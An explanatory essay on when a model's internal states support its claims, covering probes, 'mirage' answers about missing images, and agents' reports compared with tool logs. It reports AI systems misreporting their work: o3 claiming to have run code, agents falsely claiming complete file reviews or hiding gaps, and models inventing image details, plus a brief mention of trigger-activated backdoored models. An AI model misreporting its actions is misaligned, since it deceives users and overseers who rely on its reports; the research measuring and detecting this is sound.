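# When an AI system's internal states support its claims about things it has not perceived

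## Background on claims, inputs and internal states

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and users ask them about people, objects and scenes that the model often has not perceived. A user might ask where Barack Obama was born and get the answer "Honolulu", or ask what colour a ripe banana is and get "yellow". Another might ask what an X-ray shows, forget to attach the file, and still get a diagnosis. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls a confident description of a missing image a mirage.

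The wording of the three answers doesn't show how they differ. A reader deciding whether to believe one of them might hope to look inside the model at the numbers it computed while producing the answer. Whether that helps depends largely on the kind of claim, because the three facts could only have reached the model by different routes.

### Three kinds of claim and the access each needs

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a scheme that is useful for tracing those routes. Observation turns part of the world into input data, the network turns the data into an internal state, and it computes an output from that state. The paper uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. Its network receives only what the camera records. A language model similarly depends on what people have written down or uploaded.

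A claim about Obama's birthplace is a stored-fact claim, meaning a claim about a lasting fact that a model could have learned in training. Officials and later journalists recorded the birth decades ago, and the model needs to have processed some of the resulting text. When asked, it needs only Obama's name. Live video of him would not help, because it does not show where he was born.

The banana answer is an appearance claim, meaning a claim about how a kind of thing looks, sounds or feels. People normally learn such things by looking. A model can learn them from pictures in its training data or from the words of people who have looked. The words have a known weakness, which *The World of an Octopus* (2021) discusses as reporting bias: people seldom state obvious facts, such as the colour of a banana. Pictures help, though unevenly. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*,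 Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 162 models trained on images with text match words to a board of 480 colours. The models reproduced the idealised colours that people remember for foods and plants, but defaulted to blue for many abstract words.

A present-particular claim is about one thing here and now, such as a claim about what a patient's X-ray shows, or "These tests passed" from a model that writes software. Such a claim needs perceptual access, which is an input channel, such as an image, a sensor reading or a tool result, through which the thing itself affects the system at the time of the claim. More training cannot replace this access. It can teach a model what chest X-rays tend to show, but the training text contains no information about this patient's chest.

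Claims about the same subject can belong to different categories. "Bananas are yellow" is an appearance claim, while "the banana on your desk is yellow" is a present-particular claim. A model without a camera may have good grounds for the first but can only guess at the second, even if the guess is a good one.

### From text and images to activations

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates how a language model works with the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this point the numbers for "cat" don't depend on the surrounding words. The model then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, lets each position take in information from earlier positions, so the numbers for "sat"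 can reflect that a cat did the sitting. In the second step, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, with a higher probability for "mat" than for "aardvark". It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The layers add to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the numbers after layer $\ell$ are

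$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Following this back to the start, the numbers at any depth equal the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP steps have contributed so far. This is why researchers can ask which layer contributed what.

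*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model typically completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", following an account that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. At the position of the name, the early layers build a set of numbers that encodes attributes of Obama. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, and the model outputs "Honolulu".

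The layers that process text also process images. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a separate vision network in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each represented by a list of numbers. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 "visual tokens", which are then converted to lists of the length the language model uses. The model processes the visual and text tokens together in one sequence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same arrangement in another family of models. If the user forgets to attach the image, the sequence contains no visual tokens, and the layers process the remaining text as they would any other text.

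A model computes with two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine what each layer computes. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model gives higher probability to the words that come next in existing text, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. "Internal state" here means a pattern of activations. An internal state counts as an internal representation if it carries information about something and the model uses it as information about that thing.

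Whatever links Obama to Honolulu, or bananas to yellow, is in the weights, and the prompt brings it into the activations. Information about the state of a patient's lungs is not in the weights, so it can reach the activations only through the input.

### Probes, causal interventions and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a model's activations alone. To train one, researchers collect activations for many inputs for which they already know the property, then fit a simple function, usually a linear one, to predict it. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that another team trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, researchers could still tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate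 of 1.7%.

A result like that shows that the information can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for not concluding more. The probe may have picked up another property that correlates with the intended one. The model's later layers may never use what the probe found. And a sufficiently flexible probe can score well on activations that do not contain the property. A common safeguard against this last problem is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the scores. A probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones would have shown very little. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related worry about Othello. If the activations only preserved the list of moves, a flexible probe could learn the rules and compute the board from the moves, even if the model did not represent the board.

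To rule this out, researchers turn to causal intervention: they change an internal state and observe whether the output changes as predicted. In Othello-GPT they edited the activations so as to flip a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit, even where this made them illegal on the real board. Other interventions delete information or move it around. Given activations $h$ and the direction $w$ along which a probe reads a property, one can subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $w$,

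$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and see whether the model gets worse at a task that should depend on the property. One can also copy that part over from a run on a different input. Cheang and colleagues used a third method on prompts like the one about Obama. They blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted; a large shift means that the answer depended on the name. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

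Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to evaluate probes and other detectors that assign scores. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten true answers and ten false ones form a hundred true-false pairs, and a detector that scores the true answer higher in ninety of them has an AUROC of 0.9. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking and does not account for how common false answers are, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that an answer with a high score has a 90% chance of being true.

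### Aboutness, reliability and evidence

Someone who asks whether a model's internal states support a claim may want to know whether a state is about the subject of the claim, whether it is reliably right about that subject, or whether seeing the state gives an observer more reason to believe the claim than the output alone. Writers often conflate these three questions, but a "yes" to one does not settle the others.

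For Goldstein and Levinstein, a state represents the world when it has truth conditions, meaning that it is true if the world is one way and false if it is another. On this view, a state can be about something and still be false. If the model completes the birthplace sentence with "Chicago", an error that Cheang and colleagues use as an illustration, it makes a mistake about Obama. It would be hard to say what the mistake was if the state behind it did not concern him at all. A false human belief is likewise still about its object. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state be about one thing rather than another, which is the question theories of grounding try to answer.

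Reliability does not require anything like belief. A thermometer reliably indicates the temperature without believing anything. Li and colleagues make a similar point about a program that looks up the correct next tic-tac-toe position in a table. The program is always right, but they see no sense in saying it has a model of the game.

Reliability is also a property of a class of cases, and a different class can give a completely different result. When Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, it answered 3,506 correctly, or about 29%. The share was 5% for the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 52% for the most popular. Much stronger models exist now, and the percentages have probably changed, but a claim that a model is "reliable about stored facts" still needs to specify which facts.

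An observer already has the model's answer, and usually the prompt, so a reading of the model's internal states is useful evidence only if it adds something to these. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than the transcript of the conversation did. But they also describe models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe, reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. An observer who did not know the trigger could hardly have done as well from the prompt.

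On factual questions, the detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested separated correct answers from errors with little connection to the subject at an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. When the error came from a strong but misleading association, such as giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, the AUROC for Llama was 0.48 to 0.69, which at the low end is no better than chance. Their explanation is that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something connected with the subject, and it recalls both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" in connection with Obama. If so, the signal that works in the easier cases is about the model's own processing and not about Hawaii in particular, though it can still help an observer sort good answers from bad ones.

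The questions are easiest to tell apart in the X-ray case. With no file attached, the model's states may still be about pneumonia, in whatever sense states learned from text are about anything, but only what the user typed connects them to this patient's lungs. The answer may still be right if the condition is common enough. But even a probe that detected "pneumonia" in the activations with perfect accuracy would only let an observer predict what the model was about to write, and would add no information about the patient.

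It makes sense to begin with what the system had access to, since a missing input can settle the matter before anyone examines the model's internal states. The next questions are whether those states can be about the thing at all, and how much the system could have learned from text about things that people perceive. It is worth asking what a probe can read from the states, and what the readings track, only after those questions. The following step is to consider the system's own account of how it knows, and whether to treat it as a speaker, an instrument or a record. The last step is to decide how much all this should change an observer's confidence in the particular claim.

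## Checking what the system had access to

Someone who can see a model's full input can often tell at once whether the model had the perceptual access that a present-particular claim requires. Most users can't see that input. An upload can fail without an error message, and software between the user and the model can drop a file. An image can also reach the model without affecting its answer, because the model answers from the wording of the question, and an observer has to experiment to find that out.

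### Removing the image and asking again

The basic experiment is to ask a model the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. Suppose a model reports pneumonia in an uploaded X-ray. If it says it can't see an image when asked again without the X-ray, the X-ray probably contributed something to the original answer. If it reports pneumonia again, in the same lung and with the same confidence, it did not need the X-ray to produce the report, so the report is little evidence of pneumonia, even though the patient may have it.

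A different answer is harder to interpret. The model may have used the X-ray, or it may have made up one finding with the image and another without it. Models also usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ on identical input. Running each version several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

Asadi and colleagues measured what models do in the half of the experiment without the image. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images that are not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The models tested included GPT-5 itself, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they confidently described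 the missing images more than 60% of the time.

The rate depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave confident descriptions 90% to 100% of the time. Developers often include such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. Responses in the ordinary chat interfaces mentioned the missing image more often than responses from the same companies' models when the researchers called them from a program. But adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the mirages back. If software adds such a line automatically, a model could therefore confidently describe an image that failed to upload.

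The invented details are specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" when asked for the number on a licence plate, and said the plate was from Texas. GPT-5 described kidney when asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of the same non-existent newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another. Asking a second model is therefore an easy way to catch some mirages. Agreement between models would be much weaker evidence, because models that have learned from similar text may make the same guess.

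A mirage can also include a serious diagnosis rather than a normal finding. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The exact frequencies may not carry over to other settings, because the researchers tested only one model and falsely told it that there was an attachment.

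Newer tests have found similar rates. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models (models that take both images and text) on 19,004 samples and found mirage rates between 57% and 75%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports starting rates of 45% to 88% across ten base models. The tests differ, so these rates do not show whether the problem is becoming more or less common.

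*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* attributes these failures to the usual training data, which contain no examples with an absent or mismatched image. Additional training on such cases reduced the rates to between 3% and 18%, but the models then refused some requests with valid images. They no longer described blank images. The remaining failures came from wrong images of the right kind, such as one chest X-ray in place of another.

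A more demanding version of the experiment replaces a patient's X-ray with another patient's instead of removing it. A model that has learned to detect a blank input may pass the removal test and still write the same report for any chest X-ray. If the two X-rays differ in a feature the report should reflect, and the report stays the same after the swap, then the report does not depend on that feature.

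Developers can also run the comparison automatically before showing the user an answer. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of a system for heart images that did this. The system also gave its component models rephrased questions and the same questions without the image, then compared these answers with the original ones. The components still produced mirages, but the combined system's mirage rate fell to zero, and its diagnostic accuracy did not fall.

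### The mirage-score and what it measures

Companies commonly support the claim that a model understands images with its accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran six image and video benchmarks with and without the visual input and calculated a mirage-score for each model on each benchmark:

$$\text{mirage-score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

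For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (44%) in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, without seeing the images. With the images it reached 61.5%, so its mirage-score was about 71%. The four models' average mirage-scores were between 70% and 80%, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

These numbers should be compared with a baseline, because guessing earns a substantial score on multiple-choice questions. For one of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, the researchers used a version made up of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that answered perfectly with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage-score of about 50%. So a score of 70% does not mean that the model ignored the images 70% of the time. The score depends on both the model and the benchmark,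 and it doesn't identify which answers relied on the image. Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that models never use images.

They also trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions left out of its training, it beat all the much larger image-reading models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

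Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and learned how its questions and answer options tend to go together, so the comparison is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better. A test that a model can win without images is a poor measure of whether a model can read chest X-rays. The result also means that fluent descriptions of opacities and lung fields are not evidence that the model had an X-ray.

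GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that an image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the image was silently left out. This held on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues compared. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects and lower in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as though it had an image, using patterns in the question that it does not use when guessing openly. The prompt that disclosed the missing image also asked the model to write out its reason, so disclosure was not the only difference between the prompts. Whatever the cause, someone running the removal test should not mention the removal, because doing so may lead them to underestimate how much the model can produce from the question alone.

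Asadi and colleagues also discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The questions have at most five options, so random guessing would score at least 20%. The selection method may partly explain the below-chance score. GPT-5.1 had answered all the remaining questions incorrectly from the text alone, and it would score below chance if it often kept the same answer when given the image. The researchers warn against treating these accuracies as absolute measures of visual ability.

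### Whether activations reveal the missing access

Running every question twice is inconvenient, and a reader of a finished report may be unable to do it, so it would help if the activations behind a single answer showed whether the model had relied on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in two open models, the small Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-32B-VL. They studied the harder case, where the image is present but the model may not have used it to answer.

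To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of answers that did and did not rely on the image. Nobody can tell these apart by reading them, so they labelled each answer by what the model did when they took the image away. If the model gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts of the two responses), they labelled the original answer "mirage-like". If the model said it was uncertain or could not answer without the image, they labelled the original "non-mirage-like". They set aside cases where the model confidently gave a different answer, because the change could mean either that it had used the image or that it had invented something else.

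These labels are a proxy. They record how the model behaves without the image, and the researchers infer from this whether it used the image when it had one. The inference can be wrong in both directions. A model may examine a normal chest X-ray properly and report no pneumonia, but give the same answer when the X-ray is missing. The answer it gave with the X-ray is then labelled mirage-like, even though the model used the image. Another model may report that an image is missing, but answer from the text once any image is attached. Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried two other labelling schemes, which gave much lower probe accuracy, and kept this one for the main experiments. The accuracies below therefore partly reflect a choice of labels that a probe could predict.

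To remove superficial clues, the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. Rephrasing sometimes changed whether the model being tested would answer without the image. The researchers used these cases to build "contrastive" pairs, each consisting of two answers about the same image, to nearly the same question, with opposite labels. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier on only the words of the responses. The table gives accuracies for probes on the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. Chance is about 50%.

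| Model | What the classifier receives | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | Words of one response | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Ovis | Activations for one response | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis | Difference between activations with and without the image | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen | Words of one response | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen | Activations for one response | 72% | 58% | 57% |
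| Qwen | Difference between activations with and without the image | 96% | 79% | 76% |

The probes that used the difference did far better, with accuracies of 71% to 97%, and Ben-Levi and colleagues recommend them as mirage detectors. But these probes receive data from the same two runs that the researchers compared to make the labels. For a mirage-like example, both runs produced nearly the same text, while for a non-mirage-like example, one produced an answer and the other a statement that there was no image. The model's activations can therefore be expected to differ less between runs for mirage-like examples. A probe could score well just by detecting whether the two responses were similar, which anyone who has run the model twice can see by reading them.

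Probes that judge one response, as a user with a single answer would have to, were right 57% to 75% of the time, which is 1 to 13 percentage points better than the classifier that was given only the words. On the larger sets, which were not restricted to matched pairs, the word classifier did better than the linear probe on every benchmark for both models. With Qwen on VQA-RAD, for instance, it reached 77% against the probe's 61%. The activations of these models may contain some sign of whether an answer would stay the same without the image, but so far it adds little to what the text provides and is much too weak to show that an individual answer relied on the image.

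Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages arise in two different ways. With a "textual bias", the model answers from patterns in the question and ignores the image. With a "spurious image", it builds an internal representation of a picture that does not exist and answers as if it had seen that. Their main evidence is that mirage-like answers were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little text to go on. They measured how much the text helps with an index,

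$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing),$$

which compares the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $a^*$ after reading the question $Q$ with the probability after a prompt that only says "What is the answer?". For Ovis the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, then, the text tended to make the correct answer less probable, and the researchers take this to mean that the mirages there come from something other than text.

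This doesn't follow directly, because the index only tracks the correct answer. A question can lower the probability of the right answer by pointing the model towards a wrong one, and a model that then gives the wrong answer is still answering from the text. The probes also did not improve when the researchers trained them only on questions that seemed to need the image, or only on questions that did not. The researchers did not edit the supposed spurious image to see whether the answer changed, and they call the division into two mechanisms a hypothesis. If spurious images do exist, they would make internal evidence harder to use, because finding image-like activations in a model would not show that the model had seen anything.

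Miah and colleagues avoid the problem by examining the input. Their detector passes the image and the question through CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, and tracks how well the two match from layer to layer. It sorted inputs into related images, unrelated images, and blank or noisy images with 83.5% accuracy. Withholding answers on that basis reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. Because the detector uses CLIP's internal states rather than those of the model that answers, it can show that a suitable image was available but not whether the answering model used it.

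### Comparing an agent's report with the tool record

An agent here is a language model that uses tools to open files and run commands, then reads the results and decides what to do next. Its only access to the world is what those tools return. If an agent writes "these tests passed" when it never ran them, the claim is the counterpart of a mirage. Such claims are easier to check than claims about images, because the software around the model can log every tool call and an observer can compare the agent's report with that log.

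Transluce, a research lab, reported in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have run code it had no means of running. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite this investigation as confirmation that agents claim actions they never took. They also report OpenAI's explanation that the graders in o3's training had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

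Their own study measures how common such claims are when the task is possible and nobody has broken the tools. They gave agents folders of files to review for five tasks: planning work for a software team, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files for a task fit in the model's input at once. The prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

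A file counted as read if a tool result had included a single line that occurred in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In their final reports, the agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs (52.8%), did not disclose the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted that the review was incomplete in the other 152. The researchers call both the false claims and the undisclosed gaps "misleading"; together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

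An agent's statement that it had read everything was therefore poor evidence that it had. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, at most 366 of the 775 claims of full coverage (47%) would have been true. The type of failure varied by model. In its 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims of a complete review and disclosed any gap in the remaining runs. Grok 4.6, from xAI, made 8 false claims but failed to disclose the gap 54 times.

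Reviews missed more defects when agents left files unopened. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files and recorded in advance which lines an agent would have to read to identify each one. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all of those lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that something might be missing.

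In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents (additional copies or versions of a model that the main agent can call on). Requiring delegation led the agents to open more files, which made their reports true more often, but it did not make the agents more likely to disclose an incomplete review. When the review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it.

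These rates may not apply to all agent work. The study has only five tasks, which the researchers designed to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on versions of Claude Opus. Another version of that model judged what the final reports claimed, but the record of which files the agents opened did not depend on a model's judgment.

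A report can also go beyond the evidence without misdescribing any action. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studies this in a small artificial setting. The model receives a table of five candidates and a rule for which of them qualify. One relevant entry reads "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the instructions define as unknown, not false. The model may make one tool call to reveal the entry. To decide whether a final answer is supported, a program tries every permitted value for the missing entry and computes the correct answer for each. If the correct answer changes with the value, a model that names a candidate without making the call has made an unsupported claim.

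In 512 first responses, Qwen3-32B made 33 such claims, or about 6%. Google's Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times and made none. The failure therefore isn't inevitable, though Bronder ran each model with its own prompt format and did not set out to compare them. Qwen's results also varied on the same prompt. Bronder gave it each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so only once. A single good run therefore does not show that a model will check every time.

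Bronder then went back to the point where each of the 33 claims had occurred and supplied a tool response. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the response contradicted them and kept all 33 when it supported them. An uninformative response of the same form and length changed nothing. So Qwen could use the evidence when it had it, and the extra turn of conversation alone did not explain the withdrawals.

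Checking answers only for correctness would have missed 11 of the 21 unsupported claims that Qwen made in an earlier experiment with 64 cases, because those 11 happened to be true. Nobody could have told them from the 10 false ones using the table alone. An automatic rule that required a tool call whenever a claim lacked support corrected the 10 false claims and left the 11 true ones unchanged, now supported by evidence. These results come from two models on artificial tables, and Bronder does not present them as an estimate of how often deployed agents skip a check.

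### Tool receipts and provenance records

Reading an agent's whole log is slow, and the agent's own summary of it may be wrong. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes automating the comparison with signed receipts. The model can only request a tool call. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some extracted facts, and short codes ("hashes") calculated from the exact input and output. The runtime signs the receipt by computing another code from the receipt's contents and a secret key. The model never has the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

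Suppose an assistant writes that Alice sent three emails about a deadline. The checking program looks up the receipt the assistant cites, verifies its signature and confirms that it lists three results. If there is no receipt, the assistant made up the search. If the receipt lists five emails, the assistant misreported the result. If the assistant adds that Alice seems worried, the system should mark this as an inference, since no tool returned it.

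Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios and inserted errors into two thirds of them. The system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it raised a false alarm in 4% of the scenarios without errors. Errors that models make by themselves may be subtler. The signature in the receipt format that Basu prints covers the hashes but does not directly cover the count or the extracted facts. To be sure of those, a checker would need to keep the original output and derive them from it again.

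A valid receipt certifies that a tool call took place and what it returned. Basu says it does not certify that the tool was right, that the model's reasoning from the result was sound, or that a paraphrase kept the meaning. The system relies partly on the model's own labels to tell inferences from observations, so a model that labelled every inference as a tool result could get some of them past the check. If the claim is "these tests passed", a receipt can establish that the test command ran and reported no failures, but not that the tests would have caught the bug.

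The text a tool returns can mislead even when the tool has worked correctly. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found several examples in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 returned "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched and the tool had stopped at 20. Another tool's output said that it had searched the full text of a document, when it had read at most the first million characters. In both cases, the log would be accurate and a receipt for the call would be valid.

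Jeffries compared the original wording of the tool's text with a version that disclosed the limits. Three current models acted as agents, and other runs of the same models acted as verifiers, checking each answer against the tool's text. With the original wording, the verifiers accepted false answers about search coverage, totals and estimated page numbers in all 90 judgments, because the answers matched the text. With the fuller wording, they rejected the same answers in all 90.

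Even with disclosure, agents that needed the number of a page scan kept giving a document number, which the archive assigned separately. They did so in 94% of cases even when the tool's text labelled the number correctly. The new wording also included instructions on how to treat the results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of disclosure. But it does give someone checking an agent a reason to look at what the tool could have returned as well as what it did return.

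Logs and receipts also leave open which result supports which sentence. An agent may run ten searches and write a paragraph that depends on one of them, or on none. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, call this the provenance gap. They trained a model to attach a provenance record to every sentence of its answer. The record names the tool call, the piece of evidence within its output, and whether the sentence quotes that evidence, condenses it or infers something from it. A record is valid only if it passes three checks,

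$$v = v^{\text{turn}} \, v^{\text{src}} \, v^{\text{rel}},$$

where each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They stand for whether the tool call exists, whether the evidence really comes from it, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. A program can look up the tool call, but whether a sentence follows from the evidence takes judgment, for which Yu and colleagues use another language model.

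The model Yu and colleagues trained scored 93.6% on the accuracy of its provenance records, while 78.2% of its final answers were correct. The two measures are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently cite real evidence and still reach the wrong answer. It can also cite evidence that played no part in the answer. To keep such citations out of their dataset, they removed each cited piece of evidence in turn and evaluated the answer and its record again. If nothing changed, they discarded the example. This is the same experiment as taking away the X-ray, except that they removed a single line of a tool's output.

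## Whether states learned from text can be about things never perceived

Tool logs and missing-image tests show what input a model had when it made a claim. They help little with a claim such as "Obama was born in Honolulu", which the model learned from text during training. Some philosophers and linguists argue that a system trained only on text has no states about Obama or anything else outside language. If they are right, a probe could never find a state about his birthplace.

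### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when many AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his main illustration. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese words, whose entries lead to others, and the search never arrives at a thing. The learner might come to know exactly which strings go together without knowing that one of them means water. The argument has four steps:

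1. A program receives symbols and combines them according to their shape.
2. A rule that relates one symbol to another does not relate either of them to a thing.
3. So nothing the program does connects its symbols to things.
4. If the symbols still mean something, that is only because people read them that way.

The conclusion is about where meaning comes from. It does not imply that the program's output is false or useless, since people may read the output as a true sentence and act on it successfully. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved by connecting symbols to representations derived from the senses, and he expected neural networks to be good at supplying those representations.

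Language models compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. The numbers are less arbitrary than the shape of a symbol, because training gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that this similarity is still a relation between words, so it does not answer Harnad's question. They call the new version of his question the vector grounding problem.

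In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. The octopus has learned the form of the messages but has never met the coconuts and trees they describe. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between linguistic expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that the octopus has no access to it.

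The story supports two claims, one about behaviour and one about meaning. The first is that the islanders would eventually detect the octopus, for instance by asking it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière think current models cast doubt on this because they often answer such questions plausibly, so they discuss a version in which the islanders never notice the switch. The second claim is that the octopus's messages would still mean nothing except to the people reading them, and better answers do not refute that.

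Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong opinion on what the octopus represents, because the story does not specify whether the octopus has an internal state that corresponds to the catapult and affects its predictions. The octopus does carry information about the catapult, since it can predict who will say what about it. They add that a capable enough octopus could hypothesize about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see, but they concede that there is little direct evidence of language models explicitly doing this.

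### From "no senses" to "no thought"

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) reconstructs a broader argument that he finds behind several critiques of language models. The argument is that language models lack senses and genuine thought requires senses, so language models lack genuine thought. One could dispute the first premise by counting text input as a sense, but Chalmers mainly disputes the second.

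Chalmers counts something as sensing if it supplies input from the environment, involves sensory experience or uses picture-like representations. This makes his task harder, since a counterexample has to lack all three. His candidate is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It might think only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing incoherent in this description and concludes that such a being is possible unless someone can identify a hidden obstacle.

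One possible objection is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he thinks the psychological evidence favours non-sensory representations in abstract subjects like mathematics. He responds similarly to theories that tie all thought to the body or the environment, which he finds plausible for some thoughts but not all. He describes his arguments as quick and far from conclusive.

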